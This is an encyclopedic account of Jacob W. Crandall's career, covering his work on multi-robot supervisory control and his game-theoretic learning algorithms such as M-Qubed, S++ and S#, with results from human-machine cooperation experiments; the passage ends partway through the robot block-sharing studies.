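# Jacob W. Crandall: his career and his research on cooperation between people and machines

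## Training at Brigham Young University and MIT, 2000–2008

Jacob W. Crandall is a professor of computer science at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah. He designs algorithms and robots that cooperate with people, and much of his work deals with the harder case where the person and the machine have different interests. His research draws on robotics, machine learning and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He developed S++, an algorithm that learns to cooperate with a partner it meets many times.

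Crandall earned his bachelor's (August 2001), master's (April 2004) and doctorate (April 2006) in computer science at Brigham Young University (BYU), according to his curriculum vitae. According to BYU's biography of him, he then held a postdoctoral post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent eight years on the faculty of the Masdar Institute, a graduate university in Abu Dhabi, and returned to BYU in 2016.

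In June 2000, more than a year before his first degree, Crandall became a research assistant to Michael A. Goodrich, who later supervised his master's thesis and dissertation. Goodrich had trained as an electrical engineer and worked for a Nissan research laboratory before joining Brigham Young University's computer science department in 1998. His interests included human-robot interaction and multiagent learning (the study of learning programs that affect one another), and Crandall took up both. Goodrich chaired the steering committee of the main ACM conference on human-robot interaction from 2007 to 2013, according to the university's page on him.

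### How many robots one person can run

A robot that needs constant steering takes all of its operator's time, but one with some autonomy leaves the operator spare time that could go to a second or third robot. In his master's thesis, *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, Crandall (2003) set out to measure that spare time. The thesis's central idea is neglect tolerance, which is how well a robot keeps performing while its operator attends to something else.

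Two quantities make the idea precise. Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on the robot to bring it back to its peak. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a paper of 2003, had used such measures to estimate "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can handle:

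fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If an operator can leave each robot for 60 seconds and each then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator has time to attend to three others before returning to the first. The formula gives 60/20 + 1 = 4. Each robot takes 20 seconds out of every 80, a quarter of the operator's time. With a fifth robot, at least one would fall below the threshold while it waited.

Four robots is the maximum, and this limit applies only if the robots are identical and their jobs do not affect one another. A higher performance threshold lowers the limit, because neglect time is shorter and the operator has to return to each robot sooner. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others.

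Crandall could measure a robot's neglect time only by having people neglect it, so he gave his operators a second task. In an early trial for the thesis, four people drove a robot around the top floor of BYU's computer science building with a joystick in their right hand while clicking answers to arithmetic problems with their left. Crandall, Goodrich and their BYU colleagues Dan R. Olsen Jr. and Curtis W. Nielsen developed the method much further in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005).

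Forty undergraduates guided simulated robots through mazes, each using two of three control schemes. Under teleoperation, the student steered with a joystick and the robot avoided obstacles. Under point-to-point control, the student told the robot what to do at the next junction. Under scripted control, the student set a series of waypoints for the robot to follow. Once a student had finished with a robot, the software locked it for a set time of 5 to 60 seconds and gave the student a second robot to guide or two-digit sums to do. Performance was the robot's progress towards its goal as a share of the progress it could have made at top speed.

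After 30 seconds of neglect, a scripted robot was still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two schemes were at or near zero. A robot controlled by joystick returned to its peak fastest, but keeping it at an average of even 30% took almost constant attention.

Eight students then repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris whenever they had to leave the robot alone. Scripted control had a smaller lead here because the robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so a waypoint on the map did not always match the intended spot on the floor. Point-to-point control reached higher performance, but its performance fell faster, so the choice between them depends on whether operator time or robot output is scarcer.

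The idea that measurements on single robots could predict a whole team's performance goes back to *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, by Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich. For the 2005 test, 13 people provided measurements for two control schemes, point-to-point control and a more autonomous scheme in which the robot planned its own exploration. The researchers used these to predict how long three-robot teams would take to find nine goals under each of the four possible mixes of the schemes. Another 24 people then operated the teams. In simple worlds the predictions closely matched the observed times, though the data did not reach statistical significance. In complex worlds the predicted times were far too long for teams made up mostly of point-to-point robots. The operators had reduced their workload by parking robots in different regions and waiting for a goal to appear nearby, which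 Crandall and colleagues likened to a zone defense. The model assumed separate jobs, so it could not account for this strategy. It still ranked the teams almost perfectly, which is most of what a designer needs to choose between them.

### The prisoner's dilemma and short-sighted learners

Crandall's doctoral research dealt with partners that, unlike the robots in these studies, have interests of their own. He studied repeated games, in which the same players make the same kind of choice round after round and can react to earlier rounds. The most important here are general-sum games, where the players' interests are neither fully opposed nor fully shared.

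The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. In the version that Crandall used for his tests, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The highest average payoff that a player can guarantee, whatever the other does, is 1. This is the maximin value (Crandall's papers of the period call it the minimax value). A player who defects gets at least 1, while one who cooperates may get 0. Mixing the two moves at random guarantees less than 1 on average, because every cooperative move against a defector earns nothing.

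The maximin value also provides a baseline for deciding what a fair deal would be. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 3 − 1 = 2, for a product of 4. Taking turns at exploiting each other gives each player an average payoff of 2.5 and a gain of 1.5, for a product of 2.25. Mutual defection gives neither player a gain, so the product is zero. No other mixture of outcomes has a product above 4, so the bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, which pays each player 3. Crandall used the same standard in a 2018 comparison of 25 algorithms.

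A learner that considers only the immediate payoff never reaches mutual cooperation. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so two such learners both end up defecting and each receives 1 in every round from then on. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the single round because neither learner can do better by changing only its own move.

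Cooperation can become the better policy when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects from then on. Betrayal then gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperation is the better policy as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. The folk theorem generalises this result. If play is likely enough to continue, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the maximin value can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem shows that cooperation can be sustained, but it offers little help to a learner because it leaves infinitely many equilibria and doesn't explain how to find a good one.

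### M-Qubed

Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, set two minimum standards for a learner. It should be secure, meaning that it never settles on a strategy that averages less than its maximin value, and it should be able to offer and accept compromises that yield more than that value. They knew of no published algorithm that met both standards. Several were secure but failed to cooperate, and an earlier method of their own cooperated in most games but was not secure.

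Their answer was M-Qubed, short for "Max or Minimax Q-learning". It assumes that a player can see its own payoffs and the partner's moves, but not the partner's payoffs. The starting point is Q-learning, a standard technique that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In M-Qubed the situation is simply what both players did in the previous round, so the prisoner's dilemma has four. After every round the algorithm updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

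new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × value of the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.1 in the tests. The discount factor γ was 0.95, so each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 5%. Receiving 1 point per round forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points, and receiving 3 points per round is worth 60.

All estimates start at the highest possible value, here 100, which is the value of earning 5 points in every round. Actual payoffs are lower, so the estimate for each action M-Qubed tries falls, and the algorithm switches to actions whose estimates are still high. The search stops when a pattern of play yields payoffs high enough to sustain its own estimates. Roughly, when two copies of M-Qubed play each other, their estimates fall together from 100 and tend to settle at 60, the value of mutual cooperation, before reaching 20, the value of mutual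 defection.

This kind of optimism can be exploited, so M-Qubed mixes two rules for choosing a move. The first takes the best-looking action if the best current estimate is higher than the worth of the maximin value, and otherwise plays the safe maximin strategy. The second makes the same choice based on the average payoff so far. The first rule leaves room for cooperation but can be wrong when the partner changes its behaviour, while the second is safe but slow to react. M-Qubed begins with the first rule alone and shifts weight towards the second whenever the first leads to payoffs below the maximin value. It also explores a little at random, but only when it has not recently been in the situation with the highest estimate, and this exploration fades to nothing over time.

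Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed meets the security standard in every repeated general-sum matrix game, even against an opponent that knows everything about it except its next random draw. The guarantee holds in the limit, so it puts no useful bound on losses in a short game. They supported their claims about cooperation with experiments rather than a proof. Crandall's 2005 dissertation, *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games*, gives the fullest account. In 50 trials of the prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 100,000 rounds, two copies of M-Qubed reached steady mutual cooperation 48 times. In one of the failures they took turns exploiting each other, for a payoff of 2.5 each; in the other they fell into a cycle that gave one player 4 and the other 1.5. Among the rival algorithms, WoLF-PHC generally learned to defect, and ordinary Q-learners did better if they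 eventually stopped exploring.

M-Qubed also cooperated with itself in several other games, some of which call for taking turns. It failed at first in one game, which pays 1 to only one player at a time. When two copies remembered only the last round, one usually ended up averaging about 0.5 while the other got nothing. When they remembered two or three rounds, most pairs learned to alternate.

Playing against itself is an easy test, however. Paired with other learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-Qubed mostly earned more than 1 but often missed mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, where cooperation earns the most but leaves a player worse off if the partner backs out, it fell back on its safe strategy in nearly every trial. A cleverer opponent could force it down to its maximin value. The results were more favourable in a later journal version (Crandall and Goodrich, 2010), where M-Qubed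 was highly effective in tournaments among 17 learning algorithms. The dissertation names three tests of a learner: how good its final strategy is, how fast it gets there, and how many kinds of partner it can work with. M-Qubed did well on the first but was slow to learn. Its experiments allowed for tens of thousands of rounds, which few people would be willing to play.

Crandall outlined two other approaches in the same volume. He analyzed the S-Algorithm, a simpler learner that starts with a high aspiration level (its current estimate of the average payoff per round it can achieve) and lowers it until all the players are satisfied. S++ later used aspirations too. In an appendix, he described SPaM, an algorithm that does use the partner's payoffs. It aims for the Nash bargaining solution and tracks each player's "guilt", the profit that player has made by deviating from that solution. SPaM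 punishes a guilty partner until the profit is gone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both of the learners it was tested with came to cooperate, and SPaM earned nearly 3 points a round. Crandall called the work preliminary, but he had already tried SPaM with human players and thought the first results promising.

### MIT and the limits of the formula

From January 2006 to June 2008, Crandall was a postdoctoral associate in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. His supervisor was Mary L. Cummings, of the Humans and Automation Lab, who studied how people supervise unmanned vehicles. There he returned to the question of his master's thesis and tested the fan-out formula directly.

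In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings had 12 people run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze before it "blew up" with everything left inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for the work of reading a robot's sensors. The score was the number of objects recovered minus the number of robots lost.

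The number of objects people collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. With six or eight robots, people collected only about three more objects than with two, though they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than people with teams of two or four. The best team size was between four and six.

The fan-out formula could not reliably predict that from observations of a single team size. Interaction time hardly depended on team size and was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Neglect time, however, rose steeply as teams grew. Operators with two robots had little to do and kept interfering, which cut each period of neglect short, while operators with eight sent them on long errands and left them alone. The formula treats neglect time as a property of the robot, but here it also depended on how busy the operator was.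 As a result, the formula's estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the observed team, and was in the right range only when that team had six or eight.

Three other methods did no better overall. Counting the robots active at any moment had the same fault as the formula. Cummings and colleagues had proposed adding the time that robots spend waiting for attention (WT), which gives NT/(IT + WT) + 1. In the earlier example, a wait of 10 seconds would cut the answer from four robots to three. This version's estimates were steadier but too low. The method from Crandall's 2005 study also gave estimates that were mostly too low. It put the best team size at three robots when it started from teams of two, four or eight, and at five when it started from a team of six.

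Crandall and Cummings concluded that a predictor has to account for how people divide their attention. They estimated that operators picked the right robot to help less often as the team grew. Their simulation modeled how a robot performs with and without attention, which robot the operator turns to next, and how long that choice takes. Averaged over 10,000 runs, its forecasts followed the observed trends and were fairly accurate for the team size that had supplied the data. They became less accurate as the team size moved further from that one, especially when data from two robots was used to predict results for eight, because people's habits change with the size of the team. The simulated robots also always knew exactly where they were, unlike the robot in the condemned building.

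At MIT, Crandall also kept up his interest in how learning works in games, and in the spring of 2008 he taught a course called Learning in Games to 18 students. That July he moved to the Masdar Institute as an assistant professor.

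## The Masdar Institute and the S++ algorithm, 2008–2016

Crandall joined the Masdar Institute of Science and Technology in July 2008, before it had held any classes. The university specialised in advanced energy and sustainable technologies. MIT helped develop its degree programs and recruit its faculty, and MIT News reported early in 2009 that teaching would begin that September. Crandall was also a visiting scholar at MIT during his first year. He became an associate professor at Masdar in January 2013 and left in August 2016.

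According to his curriculum vitae, Crandall supervised 14 master's students and one doctoral student at the institute. The doctoral student, Mayada Oudah, studied how machines can win people's cooperation. She defended her thesis in 2017, and Crandall, by then in Utah, returned to Abu Dhabi for it. A master's student who publishes as Tennom worked on the same subject.

Iyad Rahwan was a colleague in Crandall's program, computing and information science. He later moved to the MIT Media Lab and then to Berlin, where he directs the Center for Humans and Machines, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's page *Iyad Rahwan*. He and Crandall shared a Siemens grant for smart buildings in 2012, which ended early when Siemens restructured. They went on to study how people and algorithms play games together.

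Stefano Albrecht, a doctoral student from the University of Edinburgh, visited the group from January to May 2014, according to Crandall's website. Albrecht used a list of possible strategies to work out what the other player in a game was doing, while Crandall's algorithms used such a list to choose their own actions. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) combined the two uses in one method.

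Much of the group's funding was for research on electricity. A $400,000 grant paid for work on smart power grids from 2009 to 2011. Crandall also led Masdar's side of a joint project with MIT on future grids, and Masdar's share of the funding came to almost $1 million between 2013 and 2016. Crandall wrote in *Research News* that larger networks are harder to manage, so the institute was looking for techniques that would work on large ones.

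### Regret and disappointment

M-Qubed, the algorithm from Crandall's doctoral years, needed tens of thousands of rounds to learn. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014), Crandall aimed for good results within tens or hundreds of rounds. He turned to expert algorithms, which choose from a list of ready-made strategies, called experts, instead of working out a strategy move by move. The difficulty is finding out quickly which expert suits the current partner.

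Researchers usually judge such algorithms by regret, the gap between what a player earned and what its best expert would have earned against the same moves by the partner. But a partner who reacts to the player would not have made the same moves if the player had followed that expert.

The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 once and 1 nineteen times, an average of 1.2, while a player who always cooperates averages 3. Yet the defector has no regret, because defecting was the best reply to every move tit-for-tat made. The cooperator has a regret of 2 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 5 each time.

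Crandall proposed a different measure, disappointment, which accounts for the partner's reactions. It is the difference between what the best expert would have earned if the player had followed it from the start and what the player actually earned. The cooperator's disappointment is zero, and the defector's is 1.8 points per round.

No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown partner. Crandall's proof uses a partner that cooperates forever if the player's first 100 moves match a secret sequence, and otherwise defects forever. One expert might happen to contain the sequence, but the algorithm cannot know to follow that expert. A player also cannot calculate its disappointment during a game, because it would need to know how the partner would have reacted to strategies the player never used. Disappointment is therefore a measure for experimenters to use, and S++ itself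 relies on aspirations.

### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ begins by computing a set of experts from the game's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 2014 version has twelve experts, four leaders and eight followers. Each leader has a target, such as mutual cooperation or taking turns exploiting each other, and punishes a partner who profits by departing from it. Six followers play their part in a target without punishing anyone. Another plays the safe maximin strategy, and the last learns the best reply to the partner's observed habits.

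The leaders use a tally of the partner's guilt to decide how long to punish it, an idea Crandall had already used in his dissertation. If the target is mutual cooperation, a partner that defects earns 5 points instead of 3. The leader records the extra 2 points as guilt, adds a small margin (0.5 on this scale), and defects until the tally is cleared. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner 1 point instead of 3, which removes 2 from the tally, so two rounds clear it. Over the three rounds the partner earns 7 points, compared with 9 if it had cooperated.

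Next, S++ estimates each expert's potential, the average payoff the expert could reasonably achieve. For a leader, the potential is what it would earn if the partner gave the best possible reply. For a follower with a target, it is the payoff from that target, or zero if the partner's recent moves do not fit the target.

S++ then keeps only the experts whose potential is at least its aspiration level, α. This level starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ first selects from the experts with that potential.

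S++ picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for m rounds. If the payoffs meet the aspiration level, it stays with that expert. If they fall short, it may switch at random to another expert that qualifies, and a larger shortfall makes a switch more likely.

After the m rounds, S++ updates its aspiration level. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, give the rule as

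α ← λ^m × α + (1 − λ^m) × R

where R is the average payoff over those rounds. The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 makes the aspiration level change slowly.

In an illustrative prisoner's dilemma, S++ has just two experts, whose potentials stay fixed. The greedy expert's target is for the partner to cooperate in every round while S++ cooperates only in every other round, which would give S++ an average payoff of (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The fair expert's target is mutual cooperation, and its potential is 3. If α is 4, only the greedy expert qualifies.

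Now suppose that the partner refuses this deal and both players defect for five rounds, so that R is 1. With λ = 0.9, λ^5 is about 0.59, and the new aspiration level is

0.59 × 4 + 0.41 × 1 ≈ 2.77

The fair expert now also qualifies, so S++ can offer mutual cooperation. An expert with a potential of 2.5, which proposed that the players take turns exploiting each other, would not qualify yet.

The value of λ determines how long S++ holds out for more than its fair share. Crandall used 0.99 in his 2014 experiments. With that value and a payoff of 1 in every round, the aspiration level would take 41 rounds to fall from 4 to 3.

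S++ overrides its usual choice in two cases. If it falls too far behind what the maximin strategy would have earned, it plays that strategy, which protects its long-run average. It also stays with the best-reply expert when that expert qualifies and has done at least as well as the others.

### Tests against algorithms and people

The filter also works with other expert algorithms. Crandall tested four, with and without it, against twelve kinds of partner in ten games. One was S, the aspiration learner he had analyzed in his dissertation, whose filtered version is S++. With the filter, average disappointment after 1,000 rounds was below 0.05 in every case, on a payoff scale of 0 to 1. The unfiltered versions did substantially worse. Crandall attributes the difference to ordinary expert algorithms sampling many poor strategies early on, which loses them points and makes their behaviour incoherent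 to a partner trying to adapt.

He also ran a tournament of eight algorithms in 50 randomly generated games. Godfather, a fixed strategy that aims for the Nash bargaining solution and punishes refusal, led over the first 100 rounds, but its advantage over S++ was not statistically significant. By 1,000 rounds S++ had overtaken it, and in the long run S++ matched M-Qubed. When Crandall introduced errors into the players' knowledge of each other's payoffs, S++'s results fell only slightly, while Godfather's dropped sharply.

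High initial aspirations can, however, hurt early performance. One of the filtered algorithms did worse than its unfiltered version over the first 100 rounds against Bully, a partner that insists on the larger share. The best response was to accept a poor deal, but the algorithm could not select the experts that would accept it until its aspiration level fell.

S++ was fast enough to test on people, since an experimenter can ask a person to play only about a hundred rounds. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014), an early product of the collaboration with Rahwan, describes an experiment in which 58 people played four games of at least 50 rounds each. Their partners included other people, S++ and an older learning algorithm, and nobody knew which was which. S++ earned about as much playing with people as people earned playing with each other, and the older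 algorithm earned less. Two copies of S++ did better together than two people did.

In the game of Chicken, where each player hopes the other will give way, copies of S++ at first used bullying strategies against each other and sometimes took more than 50 rounds to settle on cooperation. The human benchmark was also fairly low, because the participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, often failed to reach compromises that would have benefited both players.

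### Games with several moves per round

In all these games, each player makes a single choice per round. Many real interactions involve a series of choices, which makes the number of possible strategies enormous. Crandall introduced a method called MEGA in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, a 2015 paper funded through the agreement between Masdar and MIT. MEGA reduces a game with a series of choices to a handful of experts, and S++ then chooses among them as before. The combination is called MEGA-S++.

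His main example was a small electricity grid. Two players share a limited supply over a simulated day, and each has ten tasks to run at certain hours. Player 1 can complete a task worth 20.2 points only if Player 2 gives up one worth 5.7. Player 2 can complete a task worth 22.2 only if Player 1 delays one worth 7 until hour 6. Each favour hurts the player who does it, but both players gain if they trade favours. Two standard learning methods that ignored the history of play never found this trade, and neither of the valuable tasks got done.

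MEGA looks for possible bargains by planning as if one person controlled both players. It maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs, and different weights give different compromises. In the grid, one set of weights gives the players 11.3 and 40.0 points a day, and another gives 36.8 and 32.7. Alternating between the two plans adds a third option. From these options, MEGA selects up to five targets, including the most equal one and the one that most favours each player. It builds leaders and followers for these targets and adds a few other experts.

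Crandall compared MEGA-S++ with nine other algorithms in the grid and two further games, each lasting 500 rounds. MEGA-S++ had the highest average payoff in all three. In the grid it averaged 24.43 points per round, compared with 21.19 for counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a technique that had done well in poker. But CFR was ahead for the first 50 rounds of every game, because its short-sighted solutions were easier to establish. The next games with people lasted roughly 50 rounds.

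### Pairing the algorithm with people

Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) ran that test on MEGA-S++ and CFR in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*. They recruited 48 people at the Masdar Institute. Twelve played with MEGA-S++, twelve with CFR and the other 24 with each other. The players did not know who or what their partner was and could not communicate. Each received $5 for taking part and could earn up to $15 more, depending on the points they scored.

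The first game lasted 54 rounds and was a prisoner's dilemma in the form of a maze. Two players started in opposite corners and had to swap places. Gate A gave the shortest route, but only one player could use it in a round, and the other then had to take a long detour. In that case, the player who used Gate A scored 22 points and the other scored 0. If both tried Gate A, they scored 7 each. If both took the slightly longer route through Gate B, they scored 16 each.

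The second was the Block Game, which lasted 51 rounds. Players took turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each had three, and scored points for matching sets. The three squares together were worth 40 points and the three triangles 10, so players who alternated between the two sets averaged 25. A cautious player could secure 18 by choosing blocks that all differed in colour and shape.

Neither algorithm cooperated reliably with people, and people did little better with each other. By round 50, MEGA-S++ had reached mutual cooperation in the maze with five of its twelve partners, while only three of the twelve human pairs had done so. CFR never reached it. Two copies of MEGA-S++, however, quickly learned to cooperate with each other in the maze, and did so in the Block Game after about 30 rounds.

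The researchers suspected that people could not tell what strategy the algorithm was following, especially when it switched experts at random. They therefore added cheap talk, messages that are free to send and bind no one. Each expert in MEGA-S++ represents a plan that a person can understand, whereas most learning algorithms store what they have learned as numbers that are hard to put into words. A leader could propose cooperation and warn that it would punish cheating. If the partner cheated, the leader complained, named the move the partner should have made and announced the punishment. Afterwards it said "I forgive you" and returned to cooperating. Both games used the same phrases, apart from the names of the moves.

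Another 48 people took part in the second study. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat in front of 24 of them and spoke the messages. It gave all 24 feedback on what had happened and also announced plans to half of them. The other 24 played in pairs and could talk freely. The table gives the number of pairings, out of twelve in each condition, that reached the most cooperative outcome by round 50. Some pairings counted half towards each of two outcomes.

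| Human player's partner | Maze | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, silent | 0 | 0 |
| Person, silent | 3 | 2 |
| MEGA-S++, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| MEGA-S++, feedback only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| MEGA-S++, feedback and plans | 9.5 | 9 |
| Person, talking | 12 | 7 |

Feedback alone made little difference in the maze and a modest difference in the Block Game. When MEGA-S++ also announced plans, it did nearly as well in the maze as human pairs who talked, and it earned more than those pairs in the second half of the Block Game. Over the last ten rounds, the version with plans had significantly higher payoffs than the silent version (p = 0.003), but the feedback-only version did not (p = 0.234). People also rated the robot as more intelligent when it announced plans.

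The comparison with the silent version tests more than speech, because people in the second study could also see a robot and knew that they were playing with it. The comparison between the two talking versions is cleaner, since both groups had the robot in front of them and only the plans differed. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because each group had only twelve people, all from one institute. The robot's speech also did not depend on what people said to it, and Oudah and her co-authors named two-way communication as the next problem to solve.

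## Return to Brigham Young and experiments with human partners, 2016–2021

Crandall rejoined BYU's computer science department as an associate professor in August 2016 and became a full professor in September 2021. He and Goodrich, his former supervisor and now his colleague, shared a grant of about $99,000 from the Army Research Lab to study how people can direct large groups of robots. His curriculum vitae also lists two new courses, one on human interaction with AI in 2018 and one on social AI in 2019.

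His largest study of these years, *Cooperating with machines*, completed a project from Abu Dhabi. Crandall wrote it with nine co-authors, including Goodrich, Oudah, Tennom and Rahwan. It appeared as a preprint in March 2017 and in *Nature Communications* in January 2018. The team wanted an algorithm that could cooperate with people as well as people cooperate with each other, even in games that its designers had not foreseen.

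### A contest among 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues began by comparing 25 existing algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. They tested the algorithms on all 144 games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. The algorithms played one another for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

The team ranked the 25 algorithms on six measures. Three were an algorithm's average payoff, the share of partners against which it earned the most of any algorithm, and its worst relative result. The other three tested how it coped with changing populations. One was a simulation in which successful algorithms spread over 10,000 generations, and two were tournaments that eliminated the weaker ones.

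S++ placed first or second on every measure at every length. The table gives the ranks of five algorithms by average payoff, followed by their mean rank across all six measures and three lengths.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Godfather | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
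| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |

M-Qubed, the algorithm from Crandall's doctoral years, came 11th overall. It learns so slowly that it did well only in the longest games. Godfather, a generalised form of tit-for-tat, cannot adapt to its partner and fell behind as the games grew longer. Exp3 is designed to minimise regret, the measure that Crandall had criticised in 2014.

The comparison also shows that the rule S++ uses to select among its experts matters more than the experts themselves. Its mean rank worsened from 1.2 to 6.1 with a simpler set of experts, but to 9.1 and 17.2 when two other selection rules, EEE and Exp3, chose from the full set. S++ had one advantage over some rivals, including M-Qubed. It computes its experts from both players' payoffs, while M-Qubed has no access to the partner's.

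S++ was less successful with human partners, reaching mutual cooperation with them in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

### Adding messages to S++

Announcing plans had helped in the experiments with the Nao robot, but the robot could not respond to what people said. The new algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), both sends cheap talk and responds to it. Without messages, it is identical to S++.

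Each expert in S# has a state machine, a chart of the situations the expert can be in, with messages attached to the changes from one situation to another. An expert that punishes cheating sends messages much like the Nao robot's, from the opening proposal and warning to the final forgiveness. It praises a partner who complies and announces a punishment only if the partner has profited from deviating.

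The messages concern expectations, fairness and punishment, which arise in any game, so S# doesn't need a separate script for each game. It proposes exact moves in simple games, but when a round involves many moves, it uses phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves the partner to infer the details.

S# also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, because honest announcements can help a partner exploit it and because people use silence to show displeasure.

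S# responds to messages by adding a second filter to the one in S++. An expert must have a potential at least as high as the aspiration level, as in S++, and must also fit the partner's latest proposal. If no expert passes both tests, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, with its greedy and fair experts, suppose the partner proposes mutual cooperation. At first only the greedy expert meets the aspiration level, so S# rejects the offer. Once the level has fallen far enough for both experts to qualify, S++ might still pick the greedy one, but S# picks the fair one because only that expert fits the proposal.

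A dishonest partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation and then defecting. S# therefore takes a partner's proposals into account less often if the partner breaks them.

### S# and its human partners

The paper reports three user studies with 220 participants and 472 games in all. Judging by the numbers, the first two appear to be the Masdar experiments with S++ and the Nao robot. The third, with 66 people, tested the complete S#.

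The 66 participants played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game through a computer that hid their partner's identity. In some conditions, both players could send messages from the same list of 19 before each round. Neither saw the other's messages until both had sent their own.

Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication. They also judged S# to be human about as often as they did real people. The differences in these ratings and judgments were not statistically significant, but 36 pairings of each kind may have been too few to detect small differences.

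Two copies of S# did better than either kind of pair that included a human. Even without messages, they cooperated as often as people who could talk. With messages, they cooperated almost 100% of the time by the end of a game, while people averaged about 60%, according to Snow's (2017) news story in *Science*, *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans*.

Crandall and his co-authors attributed the gap to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke some of their verbal commitments. The team estimated that without these habits, human pairs could have done nearly as well as pairs of S#, assuming the rest of their play stayed the same.

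### Honesty, loyalty and threats

Crandall described the results to the public in moral terms. "The machine-learning algorithm learned to be loyal," he told Snow. In BYU's *Let's make a deal*, he said that "about half of the humans lied at some point" and that the algorithm was learning "that moral characteristics are good".

He added in the same interview that S# is "programmed to not lie", which describes its design more accurately. S# usually does what it proposes because it generates its proposals from the plan it is going to follow, not because it learned from experience that honesty is beneficial. "Lied" is also stronger than the paper's wording, because a person can make a commitment sincerely and break it after a change of mind.

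Loyalty involves more learning, because S# has to find out which expert succeeds with a given partner. Its selection rule then keeps using that expert as long as payoffs meet its aspiration level. Mutual cooperation usually meets that level, so S# tends to keep cooperating.

S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Its messages included "Curse you!" and "In your face!" as well as "Sweet. We are getting rich!" Its threats could still be honest, because it planned to carry them out.

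Crandall also hoped that machines could help people get along. Friends sometimes become enemies, he told BYU, and a machine that is better at compromise "can potentially teach us how to do this better". The experiments measured cooperation within a game and did not test whether people treated each other differently afterwards.

### A robot that shares blocks

S# still often failed with people when it could not talk. Tim Whiting, one of Crandall's master's students at BYU, led four studies of why. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) used the Block Dilemma, a version, played for money, of the Block Game from the Nao experiments. The paper appeared online in December 2020 and in the journal *iScience* in 2021.

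The numbers on the blocks are now values in cents, and a player without a valid set loses money. As before, the players earn most as a pair by taking turns with the squares, which the researchers called "efficient cooperation". This is risky, because a player who gives up the squares in one round has to trust the other to do the same in the next. In the safer alternative, "aloof cooperation", both players get a moderately good set in the same round.

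In the first study, 20 pairs of people played 15 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. Ten pairs could talk freely. The other ten could not talk and sat behind blinders that hid their faces, and none of them took turns with the squares. They mostly chose the safe option and earned $0.67 each per round, while people who could talk earned $1.08.

Conversation helped people find the better deal and enforce it. In one pair, the first player kept the squares for several rounds, reasoning that moving first let him dominate. The second player wondered aloud in a friendly way about retaliating and then retaliated, leaving both without a valid set. They then took turns for the rest of the game.

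The second study paired S# with itself. The copies often learned to take turns even without messages, and they almost never chose the safe option. Its payoff was below their initial aspiration level, so S# ruled it out until plans aimed at higher payoffs had failed. Some copies used bullying strategies against each other in the early rounds.

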